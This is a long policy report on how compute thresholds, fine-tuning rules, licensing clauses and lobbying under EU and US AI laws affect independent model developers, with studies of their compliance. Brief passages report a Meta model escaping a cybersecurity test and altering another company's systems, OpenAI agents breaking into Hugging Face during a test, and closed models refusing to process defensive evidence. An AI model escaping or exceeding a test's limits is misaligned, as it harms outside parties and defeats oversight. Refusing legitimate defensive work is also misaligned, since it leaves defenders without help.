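Inkling's training compute appears to be just over the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, based on figures in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. But the formula for estimating compute is too rough to show whether the model actually crossed the threshold.

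Announcements of record-breaking decentralised models often give only the number of parameters, which is a poor guide to training compute. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record with a 107-billion-parameter model trained in July 2025. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, but the company trained it on only 1.1 billion tokens before stopping to save money. That took about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of the compute used to train INTELLECT-1. Cruz describes the run as a test of the system, not a complete training run.

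Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown 5-fold a year. If decentralised runs kept growing at that rate from Covenant-72B, one would reach 10^26 FLOP in under two years. Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips to catch up with the frontier this decade. As a cautious comparison, it uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, whose network at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of that size would be over the European threshold but well below the American one.

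A regulator would also have to decide who must comply. In Pluralis's method, no participant ever holds the complete model, so the "developer" could be the company that wrote the software, the people who lent their graphics cards, or both.

Revenue and spending tests also protect the start-ups. SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that Prime Intellect claims over $100 million in annualised revenue, above the FRONTIER Act's $50 million test for a large frontier developer. But the company has raised only about $150 million, so it is far from meeting the other test, $1 billion of spending on AI.

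### Why the thresholds may stop matching capability

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to train an equally good model by using better designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency commonly range from 3 to 6 times a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls tenfold in about 2.1 years at the lower rate and 1.3 years at the higher one.

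Marin's experience suggests that small teams benefit too. Hall reports that the project's new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as its earlier one in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on the chips it used. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball model beat an older Marin model on the older model's launch tests with a tenth of the compute. Some of these gains came from Marin adopting methods that others already used, so they are weak evidence of how fast the whole field is improving.

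If these rates hold, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026 will take only 10^25 by some point between spring 2028 and early 2029. Renting the chips would then cost about $14 million even if their price never fell, which is less than Arcee spent on its whole project. A small firm could train a model as capable as those the American laws were written for, and no American threshold would apply to it. Those capabilities would be no safer than before, even though the largest laboratories would presumably have much stronger models by then.

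Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that compute thresholds were already failing in 2024. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models also improve when they use more computing on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. It is also unclear what counts as training compute, so a developer might stay just below the threshold by leaving out failed runs or the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

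Their other objection is that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too much, because computing gets cheaper. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies based on something like their annual spending on AI research. Nearly all independent developers would then be exempt however powerful their models became, which would suit them very well but is a serious weakness for anyone worried about a cheap but dangerous model.

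### Starting from someone else's model

Most independent developers start from a model that a company has released, so what they can build depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The evidence on the size of that lag conflicts. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra in September, so the lag on that test was under three months.

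A single benchmark can overstate a model's abilities, though. In December, the blogger thezvi assumed in *AI #197* that closed American models still had "a large capabilities lead". The lag is therefore probably longer than three months for general use, but no single number describes it well. Independent laboratories are further behind. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so a hobbyist who wants a strong model does better to modify one from a large company.

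Modifying a finished model is cheap. If a volunteer fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens of her own data, the formula gives 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $58 of chip time. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving finished models. In that research, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

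Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. To pass that threshold, the volunteer would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost nearly $3 million. Her duties as a provider would then cover only her modification.

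Many companies do not publish how much compute they used to train their models. If a modifier can't find or estimate this figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The lower threshold costs only about $46,000 to reach, so a small company could become a provider by modifying a model. Hobbyists almost never will, and Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects the rules to cover very few modifiers.

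The one-third rule is easy to apply, but the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A $58 modification could therefore make a model much more dangerous without creating any duty under the guidelines.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill still before Congress, would count the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification" together toward its 10^26 threshold, according to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. A new official at the Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial.

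Those criteria could matter a great deal to independent developers. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a volunteer fine-tunes it for $58. If the criteria depend on compute, her change is trivial. If they depend on whether a change weakens the model's safeguards, her change might be substantial, and she could arguably be a frontier developer who has to publish a risk report. The bill counts fine-tuning by "the developer", which suggests its drafters were thinking of the original company. This problem doesn't arise with Inkling, because anyone modifying it would have to add about 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold.

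### Who should be responsible for a modified model?

Williams and colleagues compare regulating the original developer, regulating the modifier, and relying only on guidance and ordinary liability for harm. The original developer usually has the money and expertise to test a model, and a regulator has only a few such companies to supervise. But the company cannot predict every modification. If it publishes the weights, it also cannot monitor users or restrict what they change, so many possible duties are impractical for open models. A company held responsible for everything others did with its weights might well stop publishing them, and independent developers would lose the models they depend on.

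Rules for people who modify AI models would apply to whoever made a dangerous change. They would also cover thousands of people, many without money or expertise. Williams and colleagues expect that some would leave the field and others would not comply because they thought enforcement unlikely. Modifiers may not even know that they have weakened a safeguard. But if modifiers were completely exempt, a large company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it was not allowed to do itself.

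Punishing the users who commit the harm is the obvious approach, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But punishment comes only after someone has been hurt, so it does little to prevent a catastrophe. Detailed rules on how people use AI can also burden developers indirectly by discouraging customers.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, such as considering likely modifications before release. If serious harms still occurred, they would add duties only for modifiers who start from a regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk was under control. This seems fairer to hobbyists than a compute threshold,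 because someone who teaches a model to write sonnets would have no duties, but it would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove what an anonymous uploader knew.

Many defenders of open models object to special duties at any of these points. They argue that regulators should consider only marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. On this view, if a new open-weight model gives criminals only what they could easily find elsewhere, restricting it has drawbacks and no benefit. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this view, since its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available".

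Critics reply that if regulators compare each release with the one before, every step can look small while the total risk grows. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once that total has become too large. The defenders' best answer is to measure against a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do without any AI, but that would make many more models look risky.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) rejects a separate standard for open models. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave them out, after a campaign led by Nvidia and a start-up lobby group. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that escaped from a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the same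 testing.

MacCarthy disputes the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He points out that people can remove them from closed models too, but a company that runs a closed model can notice the abuse and cut off the customer, which nobody can do for a model on a stranger's computer. His argument about enforcement is more convincing. A ban on a model that had failed its tests would not stop a determined criminal, but large hosts and cloud companies would have to remove it, and most ordinary users would not look for it elsewhere.

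If Congress adopted MacCarthy's proposal, companies like Meta and Moonshot would have to do the testing, and hobbyists would have no new paperwork. The proposal would affect hobbyists when a model they wanted to modify failed its review.

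## What have independent developers said about the laws?

Organisations that publish or host open models have mostly asked lawmakers to amend AI laws rather than abandon them. They got much of what they wanted in Europe and somewhat less in California. But companies have done most of the lobbying, and it is unclear how many hobbyists agree with them.

### The 2023 paper on the EU AI Act

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", roughly what the final AI Act calls general-purpose models. EleutherAI and five other organisations objected to parts of Parliament's text in a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. EleutherAI is a non-profit that began as a volunteer group training open language models. The others were LAION, a non-profit that releases large image datasets; the hosting companies GitHub and Hugging Face; and Creative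 Commons and Open Future, which campaign for open access to knowledge.

The paper made five requests, with mixed results:

- *Define "AI components", such as models and datasets.* The final Act describes them only in a recital.
- *Confirm that developing open components together and posting them in public repositories does not trigger the Act.* Lawmakers granted part of this, but they did not fully exempt open general-purpose models.
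- *Support an AI Office that works with open-source developers.* The Commission set up the office in 2024.
- *Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions, for example through public demos.* The final Act leaves such testing out of its research exemption.
- *Set requirements in proportion to a model's use and impact.* Lawmakers largely did so by reserving the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk.

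The paper is most convincing on why volunteers could not do what Parliament wanted. A quality management system is normally designed for a project that is working towards a finished product and has staff who know the law. Volunteers often train models on borrowed computers, so only the owner can measure the energy used. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, but for nearly three years EleutherAI had not been a legal entity, and it was unclear who would be responsible for the files.

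The coalition suggested baseline requirements, including risk assessment and technical documentation, for all foundation models on the market, rather than a complete exemption. The final Act was more lenient, since it requires neither for ordinary open-source models. The paper may have had little influence on this outcome, because France and Germany were also pressing for lighter rules on these models.

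Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, lobbied separately on behalf of "everyday developers". In *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, it complained that the draft Act treated a volunteer's fine-tuned model like a powerful new one trained from scratch. It proposed stating in the Act's definitions that sharing a model freely does not put it on the market unless the sharing is part of a commercial activity. Lawmakers kept the reference to commercial activity but did not add the explicit exemption for free sharing, so hobbyists still cannot be sure whether the Act covers them.

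### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Many technology companies and investors wanted to defeat it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face instead asked for amendments in a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August 2024 (Mozilla, 2024). They supported the bill's goals and praised its plan for a public computing cluster, but had four main complaints.

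First, developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, and the bill explained the term only as less than full certainty. Second, they would have had to identify tests that could provide this assurance even for modified versions of their models. Third, the signatories feared that start-ups and universities would soon cross the computing threshold, and wanted a new state agency to update the threshold regularly. Finally, they thought the bill's definition of an open-source model was too narrow because it left out models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

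Lawmakers amended the bill a week later. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped the new agency, and provided that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer. The last change would have protected almost every independent developer. Anthropic had also asked for several of the amendments, so the letter was not the only reason for them.

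Mozilla was still unhappy when the legislature passed the bill. The next day, 30 August, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the "serious harms" that the law might do to open source. This was close to asking for a veto, whereas the original letter had asked only for changes.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. According to the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, he thought it applied strict standards to basic AI functions. He then commissioned an expert report that influenced SB 53, which California passed in 2025. Wiener, who sponsored both bills, describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions.

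### Can a developer revoke an open licence?

The next dispute was about a clause in California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) that required providers to revoke the licence of anyone they knew had disabled the hidden disclosure. The clause mattered little to hobbyists until 2026, when Senator Josh Becker proposed removing the law's million-user threshold in SB 1000.

In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which publishes open-weight image models, in asking for changes. They argued that developers can safely build on open-source work only because its licences are permanent, and that requiring a publisher to cancel a licence could affect everyone who had built on the model. They also thought the rule was unnecessary, because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified a system and offered it to the public. They preferred the approach in the EU's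 code of practice on marking AI content, which lets open-source developers simply describe good practice in their documentation.

By then, lawmakers had narrowed the clause. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), amendments of 9 June limited it to "identifiable" licensees and stated that providers did not have to monitor how others used their systems. The amendments also cut the time to act on a known violation from 96 hours to 72. If Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, posts her weights publicly, she will rarely know who has downloaded them, so under this version she would rarely have anything to revoke.

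Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, thinks the whole objection is mistaken. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026), he argues that the widely used generators at issue are not free software anyway. He adds that permissive licences such as MIT are irrevocable but let people add terms when they redistribute the software. A company could therefore publish a model under the MIT licence with an extra term that meets California's requirements.

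Kühn also considers copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them under the same licence. The best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), already ends for anyone who breaks its terms. A distributor who cannot obey both the GPL and another legal duty must stop distributing the software.

Kühn is probably right that a developer could write a licence that complies with the law. But an MIT licence with his extra term would forbid users from making one kind of change, so many people would no longer call it open source. His reading of the GPL is not very reassuring either, because if the GPL really conflicted with the law, everyone would have to stop distributing the model, which is the kind of disruption GitHub and its allies feared.

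Other open-source supporters were divided too. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) published a template letter that people could send to their senators, saying the bill had no fatal flaws for open source. When it posted its criticism of GitHub on social media, one reader replied that the group's dislike of GitHub had clouded its reasoning.

Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the million-user threshold is gone, so the law now covers Dana's Space if Californians can use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) explains that providers can use a qualifying third party's checking tool, so she does not have to build the required tool herself.

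Lawmakers kept amending the bill after June. For example, they exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. The licensing clause may also have changed, so anyone who licenses a generator to others should check the enacted version.

### The open-weight letters of July 2026

The two letters of July 2026 were about whether Americans could keep using and publishing open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and a White House official accused the company of copying the abilities of an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Moonshot had denied such accusations. The Treasury secretary said sanctions on Chinese companies were possible.

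ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and other officials on 22 July as the Little Tech Association. They asked the government not to ban American access to Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise costs for small companies and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers. A ban would also affect hobbyists, many of whom fine-tune Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

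Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations published a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked for more computing for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets, and narrow measures against unlawful distillation. OpenAI and Google signed within a day, although their best models are closed. The letter had 77 signatories by 28 July and more than 250 by September, according to Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*.

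The signatories argued that open models help defenders as well as attackers, and they had a recent example. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack. Leading American closed models had refused to process the evidence because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. This shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but it is little evidence of whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

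Anthropic was the most prominent AI laboratory missing from the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He disagreed that openness reliably favours defenders. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

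Neither letter changed a law. An executive order of 2 June already stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, and by the end of July the administration had threatened Chinese developers but had not restricted open-weight releases. The signatories were mainly trying to prevent new rules, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the letters.

### Control, cost and uncertainty

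The most common argument in these campaigns is that a publisher cannot control what other people do with a model. In their letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared a model to a word processor, whose developer cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison works for most models, but it is weaker for a model that can find security flaws by itself, because the model would be doing the part of the crime that needs expertise.

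Slater supports open development but does not think open models should be exempt from regulation. He argues that developers' duties should match what they know and control, and that lawmakers often wrongly assume one company controls a product from start to finish. In line with this principle, California's June amendments removed any duty to monitor licensees.

Opponents of special treatment for open models think a developer who cannot recall a dangerous model should test it before publishing it. This is compatible with Slater's principle, because a developer has complete control of the weights until she releases them. The disagreement is about which models are dangerous enough to need testing, and few of those would come from hobbyists.

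The second argument is that compliance has fixed costs, which burden small developers more. Stability AI thought a company with a well-resourced compliance department could meet the European Parliament's requirements but independent researchers probably could not. The venture capital firm a16z makes the same argument about American state laws, adding that start-ups and open-source developers cannot easily keep their products out of one state or pass the cost on to customers.

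If a legal review cost €4,000, it would take a tenth of Dana's revenue in a year when she earned €40,000, but a negligible share of a company's €1 billion. Neither EleutherAI's paper nor Mozilla's letter estimates what any duty would cost. The cost must vary greatly between duties, because a paragraph about training data is much cheaper than an audit.

Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small developers or making a duty easier to meet. SB 1000 instead changed its threshold to cover providers of every size, but it let small ones use someone else's checking tool. Its supporters had a reason for covering everyone, since a student whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her is harmed just as much when the developer is small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that people had used open-source models to make "nudification" apps cheaper and more accessible.

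The third argument is that legal uncertainty discourages people from publishing models even if no regulator ever contacts them. Stability AI warned of a "significant chilling effect" in Europe, and GitHub warned that California's revocation rule could create uncertainty for many projects that depend on one another. Both were predictions about laws not yet in force.

Kühn replies that GitHub did not name any system whose distribution California's law had already prevented. This is a reasonable challenge, but it is weakened by the fact that he wrote in July 2026, a month before the law started to apply.

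Clearer drafting can reduce uncertainty, as it did when lawmakers told California providers that they did not have to monitor licensees. But SB 1000 also uses the phrase "technically feasible", which is difficult to apply to open weights because anyone who downloads Dana's model can remove the code that adds the disclosure. A court might accept that she could do nothing more, or it might expect her to build the disclosure into the weights. Dana will probably have to guess which, whereas a large company can pay a lawyer to assess the risk.

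### Who speaks for independent developers?

Several companies have claimed to speak for independent developers. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* states that the company has "represented the open source community" in talks on the AI Act since 2021. GitHub hosts many independent projects, but Microsoft has owned it since 2018. Hugging Face signed the joint statements in all three years, and Nvidia, a leader of the July 2026 campaign, has agreed to buy it. Stability AI and a16z also present themselves as defenders of small developers, although Stability AI sells AI models and a16z invests in start-ups.

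Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, so it benefits when hobbyists have more models to run, but that commercial interest does not make its arguments wrong. Companies have lawyers who can read a bill and propose a precise amendment, while Slater points out that open-source communities often lack the expertise to take part in lawmaking. Without GitHub's help, independent developers might have had much less influence on the AI Act.

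Their interests can still differ, as SB 1000 shows. In its announcement, GitHub focused on licence revocation and did not object to the removal of the million-user threshold. Revocation is a serious problem for a company that licenses models to thousands of other businesses, but the threshold matters much more to Dana, because she had no duties under the Act until it was removed.

EleutherAI and LAION probably come closest to representing independent developers in these campaigns, since they are non-profits that build models or datasets themselves. But they are well-known research groups, and their concerns may differ from those of someone who makes adapters for anime pictures. Both accepted baseline duties for every foundation model in 2023, and EleutherAI joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in supporting the goals of SB 1047, so at least some independent developers accept some regulation. Kühn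 goes further and would like many AI developers to provide the kind of transparency that California requires.

The number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of opinion among developers. A small club and a company with 100,000 employees each count as one signatory, and people who are content with a law have little reason to organise a letter. EleutherAI's paper and Mozilla's letter rely on arguments about how open projects work, not on polls of the people who run them. To measure support properly, a pollster would need to sample people who publish models, not all Hugging Face users.

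## What have they done since the rules began to apply?

Very few independent developers mention the AI Act when they publish a model, but nobody has measured how many of them comply with it. The clearest evidence concerns training-data summaries. A handful of small open projects published better summaries than the large laboratories did, and published them months earlier. The European Commission sent companies its first formal questions in August 2026, and there appears to be no publicly known fine against an independent developer.

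### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

The largest study of how developers have reacted comes from the University of Passau in Germany. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched for references to the Act in about 4.2 million repository cards, the pages that describe models, datasets and Spaces. They also searched more than a million discussion threads and the titles and messages of over 70 million commits, which are saved changes to a repository's files.

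The data cover repositories created up to 2 September 2026. By then, the marking duty and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models had both applied for a month. The download took about three weeks, so some cards include edits made as late as 27 September.

The search terms were "AI Act", "AIA", "Artificial Intelligence Act" and the law's official number, 2024/1689. "AIA" caused most of the false matches, because it is also the international language code for Arosi, spoken in the Solomon Islands, and it turned up in garbled accented text. Two coders separately read and labelled all 3,332 matching records. They agreed on 96% of the labels and settled the rest together.

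Removing false matches and non-English material left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits. The cards are 0.033% of the total, or about one in 3,000. The table shows what they contained. The study's own counts differ by one or two in places.

| Content of the reference | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about compliance or who is responsible for it | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
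| Material that explains or reproduces the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Tool or dataset for checking compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Claim that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleged violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |

Most statements about compliance are a sentence or a paragraph long and deal more with who is responsible than with what the developer did. Some developers simply assert that their model complies. Others pass the responsibility on. For example, one model card states that people in the EU who use the model accept that European rules such as the AI Act apply to what they do with it.

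A sentence like that may usefully remind users of their own duties, but it cannot transfer the developer's duties to them. If Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, put it on her Space, she would still have to mark the images.

In one of the nine claims that the Act does not apply, a developer wrote that the Act's threshold for a general-purpose model "targets models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs" and concluded that the model was exempt. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not from the Act.

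The developer may still have reached the right conclusion about that model, since the Commission would probably not treat a model below 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. But that would remove only the duties for general-purpose models. Anyone who built an image generator or a chatbot on it could still have to mark the output or tell users they were talking to an AI.

Another developer labelled a repository "uncertified" because no authority existed yet to certify it. This is a different misunderstanding, because neither the marking duty nor the training-data summary depends on a certificate.

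Hugging Face users rarely hold each other to the Act. One person started ten of the 15 discussions that alleged a violation. Other users reported that person for spam in three of those ten, and repository owners hid two. Four of the other five discussions were about licensing or copyright, such as a repository having no licence.

Of the 171 Spaces that mention the Act, 75 offer other people a tool, such as a risk classifier, a compliance checker or an agent that audits model cards. For these developers, the Act is a source of project ideas as much as a burden. The researchers did not test how many of the tools themselves meet the Act's requirements.

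### Why silence is weak evidence

Many of the 4.2 million cards don't need to mention the Act. Bingsu's face detector, for example, generates neither text nor images. A volunteer who quantises someone else's model uses hardly any training compute, so she does not become the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule. Developers who released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a training-data summary, and those with older image generators had until 2 December 2026, three months after the study's cut-off date, to mark their output.

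A developer can also comply without naming the law, for example by publishing a copyright policy, and the search would miss her.

The search also missed references in any language other than English, a considerable gap for a European law. It left out private repositories and gated ones, where visitors must accept the owner's terms before downloading anything. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that some owners might gate a model in order to comply.

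The count could also overstate how many people care about the Act. A developer with forty models can paste the same sentence into all forty model cards, and the team did not systematically check for this.

Still, very few model cards mention the Act. If 1% of the three million models on Hugging Face fell under the duties for general-purpose models, that would be about 30,000, roughly thirty times the 1,012 whose cards mention it. Nobody knows the true share, and it may well be smaller than 1%. The researchers also contrast this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for which they say reporting on compliance is common.

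They suspect that some developers are relying on the open-source exemption. This is plausible, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers must still publish a training-data summary.

### What the documentation contains

Other researchers have read the documentation itself instead of searching it for the Act's name. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise several of these studies, and most of the results are poor:

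- Kapitsaki examined 11,682 popular dataset cards. Only 3.47% described where the data came from, and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.
- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang scored 100 model cards. Technical details were usually there, but information about safety and about how to interpret the model's output was largely missing.
- Stalnaker and colleagues found that 27.6% of datasets declared a machine-readable licence, which is even lower than the 37.8% they found for models.
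- Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86% of the 100 most-downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded.

These figures are not compliance rates either, because both studies used requirements for high-risk systems. Kapitsaki used requirements related to Article 10 of the AI Act, and Mamirov's team used Annex IV. Most people who publish a dataset or a model on Hugging Face have no high-risk system, and most of those rules do not apply yet. The figures better indicate how much work developers would have to do if such duties ever applied to them.

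The licensing result matters more today because a developer needs an open licence to claim the exemption from technical documentation. A volunteer who forgot to choose a licence may therefore have to do more paperwork than if she had chosen an open one.

Yang's comparison is fairly encouraging because, if documentation is mostly missing from files that nobody uses, the gap affects fewer people than the averages suggest. But the comparison covers datasets, not models, and a model with no downloads today could become popular later.

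### Training-data summaries

Researchers have most closely studied the public summary of training data that Article 53 requires from providers of general-purpose models. Providers must use the AI Office's six-page template, which has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model. The second lists the sources of the data, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The third explains how the provider respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content.

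*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns this template into 242 questions. It scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, weights the scores by importance, and averages them into one score for transparency and another for usefulness. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether someone such as a copyright holder can find and understand the document.

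In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply to new models, researchers searched for the required summaries and found only four. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI had apparently published none. The researchers also scored a similar document they found alongside Microsoft's Phi-4 model, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
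|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, a company | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Swiss team published one summary, as a PDF, for four versions of Apertus. They filled in every field, marking those that did not apply, and lost a few points only for adding irrelevant details. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend the summary as an example for other developers. They contacted the four publishers of labelled summaries to discuss the results, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written.

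SpeakLeash is the closest of the five to a volunteer group. It describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and its summary mentions training data as specific as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken in Poland. SpeakLeash lost points for referring readers to separate papers for its public data sources instead of listing them there, which should be easy to fix. If its fine-tuning used less than a third of the compute used to train the original Mistral model, it may not have had to publish a summary at all.

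Bria's high score makes it look a little better than it should, because the company says it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires less detail about such data. Microsoft gave a bad answer to the template's question about whether it used public data, writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Little had changed by March, when the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted only four providers, all of them small, open-source or both. The lab is part of Trinity College Dublin, and two of the three researchers work there.

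The large companies then caught up in the number of summaries they published. On 7 August, days after fines became possible, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) assessed 39 summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between a C and a D for usefulness. Providers typically said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but not which version. None listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the template asks for this.

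By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Only six had an A or A+ for transparency, and none came from a large laboratory. Two were by the French start-up Pleias, two by OpenLLM France, one by the Swiss AI Initiative and one by the German company Aleph Alpha. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta received no grade above C+.

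The Swiss team's summary for the newer Apertus v1.5 fell to a B+ for transparency. The Lab grades only the data summary, so a good grade does not show that the copyright policy is adequate or that anyone has checked the listed sources against the training data.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, the auditors' article for Tech Policy Press, describes open-source developers as the leaders in transparency. One likely reason small projects did so well is that a team that has already published its data can fill in the template without revealing a secret or giving a copyright holder new grounds to sue.

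Openness about data seems to matter more than size or open weights. Being small does not help by itself. Midjourney, a small company compared with Google, keeps its models closed and has a D for transparency. Black Forest Labs publishes weights, but the Lab could find no summary for four versions of its FLUX.2 model. Three models from the Italian firm Almawave also lack summaries.

The sample is also selective, because the Lab can only grade small developers who have written a summary. Those who wrote one early were probably the most conscientious, so we can learn little about everyone else from their grades. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, funded the research, but the Lab publishes its notes on each summary so that readers can check its grading.

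The 80 summaries and the 46 models that the Lab lists as missing one would imply a compliance rate of 63%, but that figure is unreliable because the Lab calls its list of missing models preliminary, and it is plainly incomplete. Neither list includes anything from Alibaba, Moonshot, Ai2, Arcee, Nous Research or Marin. Both also omit Covenant-72B, which took nearly five times the compute that the Commission suggests as the threshold for a general-purpose model. Some of these developers may have published a summary that the Lab has not found, and others may not be required to publish one.

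The 80 also include old Microsoft models whose deadline is still to come. Hobbyists' fine-tuned models are absent, which makes sense because hardly any would count as new general-purpose models.

### Marking generated images and text

The duty to mark AI-generated content probably covers many more independent developers, but the best study of it dates from before it applied. In *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) tested 50 popular image generators, making at least two pictures with each. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's.

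The researchers then looked for any machine-readable sign that the picture was AI-generated. They read its metadata (information stored in the file alongside the image) and ran the available tools for detecting invisible watermarks. They also searched each system's documentation and, where possible, its code.

They found marking in 19 of the 50 systems, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. The results depended heavily on who ran the system:

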